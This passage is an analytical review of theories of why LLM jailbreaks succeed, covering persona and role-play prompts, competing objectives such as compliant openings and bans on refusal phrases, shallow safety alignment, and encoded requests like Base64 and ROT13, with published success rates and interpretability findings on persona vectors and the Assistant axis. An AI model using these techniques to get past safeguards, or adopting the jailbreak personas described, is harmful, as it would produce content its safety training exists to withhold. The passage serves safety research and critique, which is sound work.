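Claude v1.3 had no system prompt. The main results don't include a figure for the Evil Confidant message on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a larger set of 317 requests, AIM succeeded 86 percent of the time on GPT-4 and again never succeeded on Claude.

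The persona theory doesn't by itself explain why AIM succeeded on nearly every request with one model and on none with another, since all three models had learned from large amounts of text with unscrupulous people in it. If anything, the theory suggests the wrong order for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4 was more capable and presumably better at staying in character, but role play worked less well on it. Safety training is the likelier explanation, since OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5.

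Claude seems to have learned to reject a recognizable kind of prompt rather than to stay in character. It refused even a harmless request when it came inside these role-play prompts, and a helpful assistant secure in its own character would have answered. A defender of the persona theory can argue that Anthropic had made the Assistant harder to displace, which fits the evidence Wei and colleagues cite that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. But that explanation requires knowing about the training, and anyone who knew about it could have predicted the zeros without a theory of characters.

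Evil Confidant is a problem for Nardo's version in particular. If a model's training makes its exact opposite easy to bring out, an openly evil confidant should be among the best characters to ask for, but it failed on every request. Yet it succeeded on about half of them on GPT-4 once Wei and colleagues moved it to the system prompt. The character was the same, but the text now stood where developers put their instructions, and it replaced the usual line telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. A persona theorist could argue that removing that line helped because the evil character no longer had a good one to compete with. Just as plausibly, GPT-4 gave more weight to whatever appeared in the developer's position.

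### Larger collections, and newer models

In 2023, Liu and colleagues collected 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and sorted them into ten patterns. Inie and colleagues report that Liu's team found the prompts could consistently get around ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios. This established that the prompts people shared did work, but because people post their successes on Jailbreak Chat, the collection can't show how often role play fails.

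*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) used the theory to design attacks. The researchers had a language model write prompts that steer the target toward personalities willing to comply with a given kind of request. GPT-4 gave harmful responses 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.23 percent for the unmodified requests. The theory partly passes the new-attack test here, because the researchers started from it and got a large number of working prompts. But an automated attack that didn't use personas might also have done far better than 0.23 percent.

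Prompts from the same project still work on some later models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm, on three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The attacks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, while the questions alone drew harmful responses 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. The attack success rates may be higher than an ordinary user could achieve, because the personas were in the system prompt, and that placement had made a large difference to Evil Confidant's results.

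In Franco's tests of Anthropic's 2026 models, which are leading commercial models, role play was one of six fixed templates that almost never worked. It succeeded on at most about 1 percent of requests to either model. A newly written character might do better than a fixed template. Still, with success rates ranging from about 1 percent to almost 90 percent, knowing that an attack uses a persona is little help in predicting whether it will work unless one also knows the target model.

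### Looking for the character inside the model

Success rates can't reveal whether a model is playing a character in any meaningful sense. Researchers with access to the inside of a model can look more directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits seem to correspond to directions in that space. Once researchers have found such a direction, they can "steer" the model by adding some of it to the activations while the model writes:

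new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. The method starts from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The researchers obtain one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

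persona vector = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Marks and colleagues report that adding vectors for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy to a model produced the matching behavior. System prompts and examples in the conversation moved a model along the same directions as training did. This supports an important part of the theory, that a prompt can change something inside the model that resembles a character trait. The implications for jailbreaks are less clear, because an obliging character may give an attacker more useful information than a spiteful one.

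OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started with versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had already made broadly misaligned. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. One that they named the "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehavior most strongly. Marks and colleagues report that strengthening it increased the misaligned behavior and suppressing it reduced that behavior. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

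*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four models with downloadable weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 percent of responses, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

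These two studies are good evidence that models learn bad characters from pretraining text and that later training can bring them out. But in both studies the change came from fine-tuning, so they don't show that a role-play prompt works by activating the same features. The jailbreak-persona features that Vetter and colleagues found do make that explanation more likely.

### The Assistant axis

Lu and colleagues did study role-play prompts. They began with a list of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every prompt went with the same 240 questions, which produced 1,200 responses per role. A judge model discarded responses that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.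 In all three models the main direction ran from figures such as bards, ghosts and hermits at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The model's default behavior lay close to the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant axis as

Assistant axis = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average activations over all fully played roles)

Steering two base models, which had only been pretrained, toward the Assistant end of the same axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. So the Assistant seems to have developed from human characters the models learned in pretraining, as Marks and colleagues argue. However, their essay isn't independent of this work, because Jack Lindsey co-wrote the essay as well as *The Assistant Axis* and the persona vectors paper.

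The end of the axis opposite the Assistant fits Nardo's version badly. It was more dreamy and theatrical than wicked, and models that Lu and colleagues steered far toward it often began to speak like mystics.

Steering the models toward the Assistant during persona attacks made harmful responses much less common. The models mostly gave harmless answers on the same topic and seldom refused outright. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist would suggest boycotts when asked about disrupting businesses. Steering away from the Assistant raised the attacks' success rate only slightly, perhaps because it was already so high.

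Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler method that interferes only when a model strays too far. They call it activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v for the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v for the model's position along it, and τ for the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 2, the formula adds 3, raising it to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. With the cap applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, harmful responses to persona attacks fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of general ability. Lu and colleagues picked this setting from many because it did well on such prompts, so the reduction may be slightly overstated. If attacks succeed 65 to 89 percent of the time without the cap, a 60 percent cut still leaves them succeeding 26 to 35 percent of the time. Either the cap was too loose or a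 good part of the attacks' success doesn't depend on leaving the Assistant's region.

A model can play a character without doing what the character would do. In one conversation, the attacker asked Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Without the cap, Qwen consistently gave unethical information. With the cap, it still took the role but refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives. The simple persona theory, in which the character decides what the model does, doesn't predict this behavior.

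The uncapped version of this conversation also counts against Nardo's conjecture that the bad character takes over permanently. When the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, the model moved back toward the Assistant. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Across thousands of simulated conversations, the model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. An attacker who sets up a character and then asks for practical instructions may therefore move the model back toward the Assistant.

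Lu and colleagues also ran a two-turn test on Qwen. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a plain harmful request. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, which means distance from the Assistant accounted for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Responses from the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon did more harm. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harm possible, and the choice of character seems to affect how much harm the model does.

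These findings come from three mid-sized models that Lu and colleagues ran without step-by-step reasoning. We don't know whether the axis works the same way in the largest commercial models.

### Refusals that don't belong to the Assistant

Marks and colleagues describe a model that kept refusing when the Assistant wasn't speaking, though it should have stopped if refusing is part of the Assistant's character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no conversation or assistant in the text, and the model changed the subject every time. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They also mention research that found that a small share of features, under 1 percent in one study, exist only after later training, and that these often relate to behavior such as refusal. Some of what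 makes a model refuse may therefore be added by later training, separately from any character.

Attacks that use strings of nonsense are also hard for the persona theory to explain, because no one would expect an assistant to become more obliging when given gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these attacks to bugs that impair the model's performance of the Assistant, and compare them to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk. They may well be right, but a theory is hard to disprove if any attack that doesn't fit it can be treated as a bug. They also say they are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains.

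### Character or instructions?

In Wei and colleagues' explanation of DAN, the character is mainly a convenient way to deliver instructions. The prompt contains many instructions for playing DAN, and models follow instructions because their training rewarded it. It also asks for answers that begin with DAN's name, and a refusal is unlikely after such an opening. If this explanation is right, a list of instructions without a role should work too.

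Orders have some success without a character. On GPT-4, orders that ruled out the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25 percent of requests. AIM worked on 75 percent, but it combines several techniques, so the difference can't be attributed to its character. Evil Confidant had both detailed instructions and a willing character, so its failure doesn't show which matters more. The best evidence that character matters in its own right comes from Lu and colleagues' test, where the angel and the demon led to different amounts of harm without any list of orders in the harmful request. This evidence would be stronger if the prompts for the two roles had been identical except for the name, since a description of a demon may itself encourage harm.

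An experimenter could test whether the instructions or the character make the attack succeed by attaching the same list of instructions to a willing character, to an upright one such as a safety inspector, and to no character at all, keeping the length and the harmful requests the same. If the instructions are responsible, all three versions should succeed about equally often. If the character is responsible, the version with the willing character should succeed much more often than the others, and it should keep most of its success when the list is cut to a single line naming the role. It is also possible that the instructions work only when they suit the character, which neither explanation predicts.

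Activation capping could provide a second test of the persona theory, if researchers applied the same cap to persona prompts and to bare lists of orders. The result would show that persona prompts work by drawing the model out of its usual character only if the cap weakened them much more than the lists. The 60 percent fall alone may not support the theory. Lu and colleagues think the Assistant end of the axis partly encodes harmlessness itself, so holding a model there might weaken any attack, with or without a character.

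## Competing objectives: attacks set helpfulness against safety

If a jailbreak persona is mainly a way to deliver instructions, we still need to explain why a model would follow those instructions into a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues proposed the theory of competing objectives in 2023, and it is still among the most prominent explanations in the research literature. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and on most requests these aims agree. According to the theory, an attack creates a conflict between them, so that the rest of the model's training makes the safe response unlikely.

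The conflict is already present during training. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. Roughly, its training maximized

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward reflects what human raters prefer, including safe behavior. The other two terms keep the model close to what it was before this training, and β and γ set how much they count. Training adjusts the model's weights to balance all three terms, but the model doesn't calculate the sum when it answers a user.

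The clearest example is an attack that asks the model to begin its response with some cheerful, compliant words. It has two steps:

P(opening, then harmful answer | prompt) = P(opening | prompt) × P(harmful answer | prompt, opening)

Instruction following raises the first factor because the opening looks harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining raises the second because, in ordinary text, people who have just agreed enthusiastically to do something seldom refuse in the next sentence. A related attack forbids the usual phrases of refusal. A model that follows this rule can't begin a refusal, so it begins an answer and then continues it.

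### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues compared 30 methods, including the plain request, on 32 curated requests. They took all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and chose another 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data to cover each of its 17 kinds of harm. Both companies had used such examples in their safety work, so getting answers to these requests should have been difficult.

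They also had GPT-4 write 500 more requests, then removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without an attack. They didn't look at the remaining 317 until they had collected all the data. They tried only the three best attacks on this larger set. In the main runs, the models always chose the most probable token, so randomness in sampling had little effect on the results.

The researchers labeled each response by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear. The unclear label covered cases where the model misunderstood an encoded request or answered a different question. The researchers didn't score the answers for quality or accuracy, though they report that many looked informative.

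Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) later used a stricter measure in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tested 37 attacks, including some from the 2023 paper, with 313 requests on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals scored 0, and other responses scored between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing they were. Most attacks scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. The 2023 percentages are therefore best read as how often an attack avoided a refusal, which is what the theory is about, rather than how often an attacker got something useful.

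### What the ablations establish

Wei and colleagues also ran two ablations. They replaced the compliant opening in one attack with a neutral greeting. In another attack, they reversed the rules against refusing, so that the prompt invited the model to apologize and add disclaimers.

| Attack, on the 32 curated requests | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude v1.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | 28 | 22 | 0 |
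| Neutral opening | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Rules against refusing | 28 | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules about style only | 69 | 22 | 25 |
| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With 32 requests, the percentages for GPT-4 correspond to about 7 successes for one version of the openings and 2 for the other, and 8 and 0 for the two versions of the rules. If the two versions were equally effective, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.15 for the openings and 0.005 for the rules (two-sided Fisher's exact test), so only the difference for the rules is clear on its own.

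Fisher's test treats the two groups as independent, but here both contain the same requests. A paired test would count only the requests on which the two versions had different results. For the openings, the split would be 5 to 0 (p = 0.06) with the most favorable overlap and 7 to 2 (p = 0.18) with the least favorable. For the rules, it must be 8 to 0 (p = 0.008). Pairing doesn't change the conclusion for GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the openings scored about 9 against 1 (Fisher p of about 0.01), which is stronger evidence for the compliant opening than the GPT-4 result.

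The zeros for Claude v1.3 are harder for the theory to explain. Anthropic had also trained its model to continue text and follow instructions, yet the theory's standard example never worked on it. The attack may have failed at the first step of the two-step formula. In the failed attempt that Wei and colleagues print, Claude refused from its first words, so it never wrote the opening and had nothing compliant to continue. The theory is compatible with this, but it gave no reason beforehand to expect it from Claude and not from GPT-4.

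The controls weren't ideal either. Reversing the rules removes the attack but also encourages the model to refuse. The compliant opening was written in the voice of a gleeful villain, so a persona theory could also explain its success.

The style rules in the table come closer to a neutral control, because they only restrict style, such as the use of long words, and don't forbid refusing. They worked almost as well as the rules against refusing on GPT-4, and worked far better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues explain that a model's refusals are written in a professional style, which is hard to produce without long words. Another possibility is that any list of odd constraints helps, whether or not it makes refusing harder. Testing equally odd rules that still allowed the standard refusal would distinguish the two explanations.

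### Theory or skill?

The strongest attacks used several techniques at once. The first combined the compliant opening, the rules against refusing and an encoded request. The second added style rules, and the third added a request for website content in a set format.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude v1.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combination | 0 | 56 | 66 |
| Second combination | 3 | 69 | 84 |
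| Third combination | 3 | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The third combination did about as well on the 317 unseen requests, succeeding on 93 percent with GPT-4 and 87 percent with Claude, so it was not tailored to the 32 requests the researchers had worked with.

All three combinations encode the request, so they draw on mismatched generalization as well as competing objectives, and their success can't be credited to either theory alone. It's also unclear how much combining the techniques helped. If an attacker had tried the three parts of the first combination separately, and each succeeded independently of the others, at least one would have worked on about 62 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 47 percent to Claude. Combined in a single prompt, they worked on 56 percent and 66 percent, respectively. By this rough comparison, the techniques reinforced one another on Claude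 but not on GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues present the new attacks as a test of their principles, which led to attacks that worked on two of the best models of the time. But they don't compare these attacks with what equally able people could have produced with the same effort and no theory. AIM, a role-play prompt from the sharing site Jailbreak Chat, did better on GPT-4 than two of the three combinations. Its author may never have heard of competing objectives, although the prompt also prescribes how answers should begin. Practitioners may have found the principles by trial and error, or long prompts full of instructions may have tended to work for some other reason.

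The 100 percent figure is weaker evidence for the theory than the results for the combinations. It counts a request as answered if any of 28 attacks worked, and trying more attacks raises such a figure whatever the attacks are based on. The 28 include four prompts from the sharing site and the ablated versions. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the encoded requests, the combinations contributed almost nothing, while two of the role-play prompts worked on nearly every request. Souly and colleagues got a similar result under their stricter scoring. Choosing the best attack for each request gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99, although the best single attack averaged about 0.74. The 100 percent figure does show that these models had no reliable defense against a persistent attacker.

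### Can the theory fail?

Critics can object that the theory explains any outcome after the fact. Every jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained not to do, so proponents can always find some other part of its training that favored the harmful response. If the attack fails, they can say that safety training outweighed the competing objective.

Overlap between the theory's categories gives the critics some support. Wei and colleagues list requests for an unusual output format, such as JSON, under mismatched generalization, but they also tested a request for JSON as a style rule, which they count under competing objectives. The theory also doesn't explain why AIM worked so well on GPT-4 while Evil Confidant never did, since both combined a role with detailed instructions and a prescribed opening.

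*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) sorts published attacks into competing objectives, mismatched generalization, lack of robustness, and a mixed group for attacks that fit more than one category. Because lack of robustness covers insufficient training and the mixed group covers combinations, it is hard to imagine a successful attack that wouldn't fit somewhere. The paper's example of competing objectives, a harmful request disguised as an educational question, fits the persuasion theory equally well. The taxonomy may be useful for organizing defenses, but the fact that every attack has a place in it isn't evidence for the competing-objectives theory.

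The ablations are a better answer to the critics because they would have shown the proposed mechanism to be wrong if the neutral opening had worked as well as the compliant one.

Researchers can also look for the competition inside a model. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that moves a phrase inviting continuation from the user's message to the start of the model's response. They examined attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To find the heads that mattered most, they copied the activations of one head at a time from an attacked run into a normal run and measured how the predictions changed. They then switched off individual heads, calling a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it and a continuation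 head if the attack succeeded less often.

On the Llama model, the attack succeeded on 58 percent of requests from one benchmark. Making three safety heads five times as strong lowered this to 16 percent, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92 percent. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on the same attack. A comparison with random heads is more informative. Deng and colleagues adjusted the model's scores for each next token as follows:

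new scores = normal scores + α × (scores with safety heads amplified − scores with continuation heads amplified)

With the identified heads, success on the same benchmark fell from 58 to 10 percent, compared with 53 percent for random heads. On Qwen, it fell from 68 to 7 percent, compared with 67 percent for random heads.

The results support the idea that separate influences pull a response in opposite directions. They also complicate it, since the safety heads seemed to help Llama recognize harmful requests but helped Qwen carry out refusals. Deng and colleagues cut responses off after 32 tokens, so they measured how a response began more than how harmful it became. They also studied one kind of attack on two small models.

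### Safety training that is only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more precise version of the theory in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. Training can make a harmful answer improbable just by making its first token improbable, even if the tokens that would follow remain as likely as before. An attacker who gets the model past the first few tokens then meets little resistance.

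Qi and colleagues supported this with several experiments on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models. They first tested the base versions, which had no safety training, by starting each response with a few words of refusal. Across 330 requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 percent to between 2 and 16 percent for Llama, depending on the words, and from 85.4 percent to between 1 and 14 percent for Gemma. A base model can already finish a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by training the model to start one. The chat version of Llama did begin 96 percent of its responses to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

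To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base version on the text of harmful answers, token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over possible next tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) ÷ Q(token)]

which is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had left the models' predictions about the rest of a harmful answer mostly unchanged.

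The researchers then wrote the start of a harmful answer into the model's response. This tests only the second step of Wei and colleagues' mechanism, because the model no longer has to agree to write the opening. On Llama's chat model, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time with five tokens and 57 percent with 40. Most of the effect came from the first few tokens, as the theory predicts, though with longer openings the attacker supplies part of the harmful content.

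The account also predicts that teaching the model to refuse after it has begun to comply should help. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. People are unlikely to write such text naturally, which helps explain why ordinary safety data lacks it.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before (%) | After (%) |
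|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix, first set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix, second set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The fall for harmful openings is large but not very surprising, because the new training included almost exactly that attack. The other rows are a harder test, because they cover two kinds of attack that weren't in the training. An optimized suffix is a string that a program searches for and adds to the request, usually by maximizing the chance of a compliant opening. Varying the sampling settings makes the model more likely to produce such an opening by accident. Both attacks became less effective, which is good evidence that they depend partly on the same weakness. The suffixes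 still worked on 18 to 19 percent of requests, so they probably exploit other weaknesses too.

Fine-tuning provided further support. Training a chat model on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six small updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. When Qi and colleagues used a training method that kept those early predictions nearly fixed, the rate after full training was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for the ordinary method.

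*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar benefit with a different training method. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response. The models also resisted compliant openings better.

### Why the training stays shallow, and what depth leaves out

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the shallowness of safety alignment to a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has started. When training pushes a model toward a particular token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A base model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so the push is strong. Once the refusal is under way, the model already gives the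 remaining words a higher probability, so the push on them is weaker.

Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. They acknowledge that the data support only a weaker form of the assumption, so the mechanism probably explains shallow training only in part.

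They also found that a short harmful passage inserted into a refusal already well under way could turn the rest of the response harmful, so depth isn't the whole problem. A longer refusal offers no protection if the model continues whatever came last. They propose training a model to recover at any point in a response, not only near its start. Their attack, like the harmful openings in Qi and colleagues' tests, requires control over the model's output, which an ordinary user of a chat product may not have.

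Even when its safety training is shallow, a model may represent an answer as harmful while continuing to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harmful content became clearer as a harmful response went on. These signs were faint in the response's own tokens but strong when the researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. This fits the idea of competing objectives better than the idea that safety training stops having an effect after a few words.

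### Would scale solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not by itself remove competing objectives, because they result from what training optimizes. Their own limited data fit this prediction. Attacks that asked for a compliant opening or set rules against refusing worked nearly as well on GPT-4 as on its smaller predecessor, even though OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was much better at refusing.

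Later comparisons haven't found that size reliably protects a model. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a negligible correlation between size and average attack success (+0.11) among small models. With attacks written in meaningful language, larger models were sometimes more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their better understanding of instructions. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggests that larger ones were safer but could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time against one model with 7 billion parameters and 18 percent of the time against another with 8 billion. Differences in training can hide or mimic an effect of size, so these comparisons are only a loose test of the forecast.

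Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a more interesting challenge. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to consider safety rules as it reasons. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. A strong model receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and a response. The developer removes the rules from the prompt, keeps the good examples, and trains a model on them, often followed by reinforcement learning. The trained model then has to recall the rules itself. Because this method changes the training and not just the model's size, its success wouldn't refute Wei and colleagues, but one might hope that a model that thinks about the conflict would resolve it correctly.

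Pathmanathan and Huang used the method on six models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that unsafe behavior remained. When they drew eight responses to a request on which a model had failed, often more than half were safe. The unsafe responses were closer to what the model would have written before the safety training. Choosing the response least like the original model's internal state lowered attack success by an average of 28 to 35 percent, depending on the benchmark.

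They attribute the unsafe responses to the original model, as the theory of competing objectives would predict if the old tendencies survive alongside the new ones. However, safety training changes a model by making it refuse, so on almost any theory refusals would differ more from the original model's behavior than unsafe responses do. The result would look much the same if the training had failed to cover some requests.

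In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked whether a model's reasoning affects its decision to refuse or comply. They studied four reasoning models with downloadable weights, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would refuse using only the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84 to 95 percent of the time.

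The researchers also compared the same models with their reasoning switched on and off, since a predictable decision could still be a good one. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of requests. Where it changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B became less willing to answer either, so none got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different decisions, even when the text appeared to go back and forth.

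These findings extend the idea of shallow safety training to models that seem to deliberate. They also place the decision earlier than Qi and colleagues' experiments suggested, because the signal rose sharply as the model finished reading the prompt, before it wrote anything. Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful requests because the models already resisted most of the standard ones, so the study doesn't show that reasoning models are generally easy to attack.

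Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted short irrelevant passages into models' reasoning and found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust. The smallest models also resisted best in a jailbreak version of the test, perhaps because the larger models were better at continuing from whatever their reasoning contained.

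Evidence from leading commercial models is harder to interpret. Franco's fixed templates almost never worked on two of Anthropic's 2026 models, but they included no separate test of compliant openings or rules against refusing. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports success rates of 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for the newer Fable 5.1 on the two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three. Even allowing for Franco's change of attacking model before the last round, these figures show no steady improvement from one version to the next.

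The modest version of the forecast, that making models larger is not enough by itself, has held so far. The forecast is much less informative about what better training could achieve. Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to build in human values from pretraining onward, instead of adding safety after a model has learned other behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tries this by adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text, but still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

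## Mismatched generalization: attacks use inputs that safety training did not cover

The three attacks that worked best on Claude v1.3 in 2023 all encoded the harmful request. Competing objectives don't explain why encoding should help, so Wei and colleagues proposed another theory, mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied, so a model learns to handle many kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse.

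Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models learn it from pretraining text, but safety training in 2023 probably included few or no harmful requests in Base64. According to the theory, a model follows such a request as it would any other because its refusal training has no effect. Wei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ciphers, translation, split-up words, unusual output formats and prompts that bury a request among unrelated ones.

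### What the theory predicts

The theory implies that an attack depends on two quantities:

ASR ≈ U × (1 − R)

An attack of this kind succeeds when the model understands the request and does not refuse it. Suppose a model understands 5 percent of requests in some cipher and refuses 60 percent of those, so the attack succeeds 2 percent of the time. If a later model understands 95 percent and refuses at the same rate, the attack succeeds 38 percent of the time. If the developer then extends safety training to the cipher and the refusal rate rises to 98 percent, the success rate falls back to about 2 percent.

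If mismatched generalization explains these attacks, an encoding should start to work when models learn to read it and stop working when safety training covers it. The theory would be hard to defend if an encoding worked on models that couldn't read it, or kept working on models that had learned to refuse requests written in it.

### Encodings in the 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tried several encodings on their 32 curated requests. Responses that were neither harmful nor unclear were refusals.

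| Form of the request | GPT-4: harmful (%) | GPT-4: unclear (%) | Claude v1.3: harmful (%) | Claude v1.3: unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 for request and answer | 34 | 0 | 38 | 6 |
| Base64 for request only | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Base64 for answer only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places | 16 | 62 | 3 | 91 |
| Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking symbols | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
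| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode Base64. When both the request and the answer were encoded, 91 percent of its responses were unclear and 3 percent were harmful. As the theory predicts, this inability made the weaker model safer against the attack.

The ROT13 results also fit this explanation. GPT-4 responded clearly to only 12 of the 32 requests, and 5 of those 12 responses were harmful. With Base64, 11 of 32 responses were harmful. ROT13's lower success rate therefore seems to reflect GPT-4's difficulty reading ROT13 more than better refusals, though 12 responses is a very small sample.

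The Base64 ablation is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the attack works because safety training never covered Base64 requests, encoding the request alone should be enough, but that worked on only three requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. Encoding both the request and the answer succeeded 34 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 38 percent on Claude, far above the 15 and 3 percent or so expected if the two had contributed independently. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. However, encoding only the answer worked on two requests to GPT-4, just one fewer than encoding only the request, and on one request to Claude, one more.

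They suggest that how an answer begins influences whether the model refuses, as it does when an attacker asks for a compliant opening. If safety training is as shallow as Qi and colleagues found, a model may have learned to write its stock refusals in English but not in Base64. The gap in safety training would then concern the form of the answer at least as much as the form of the request.

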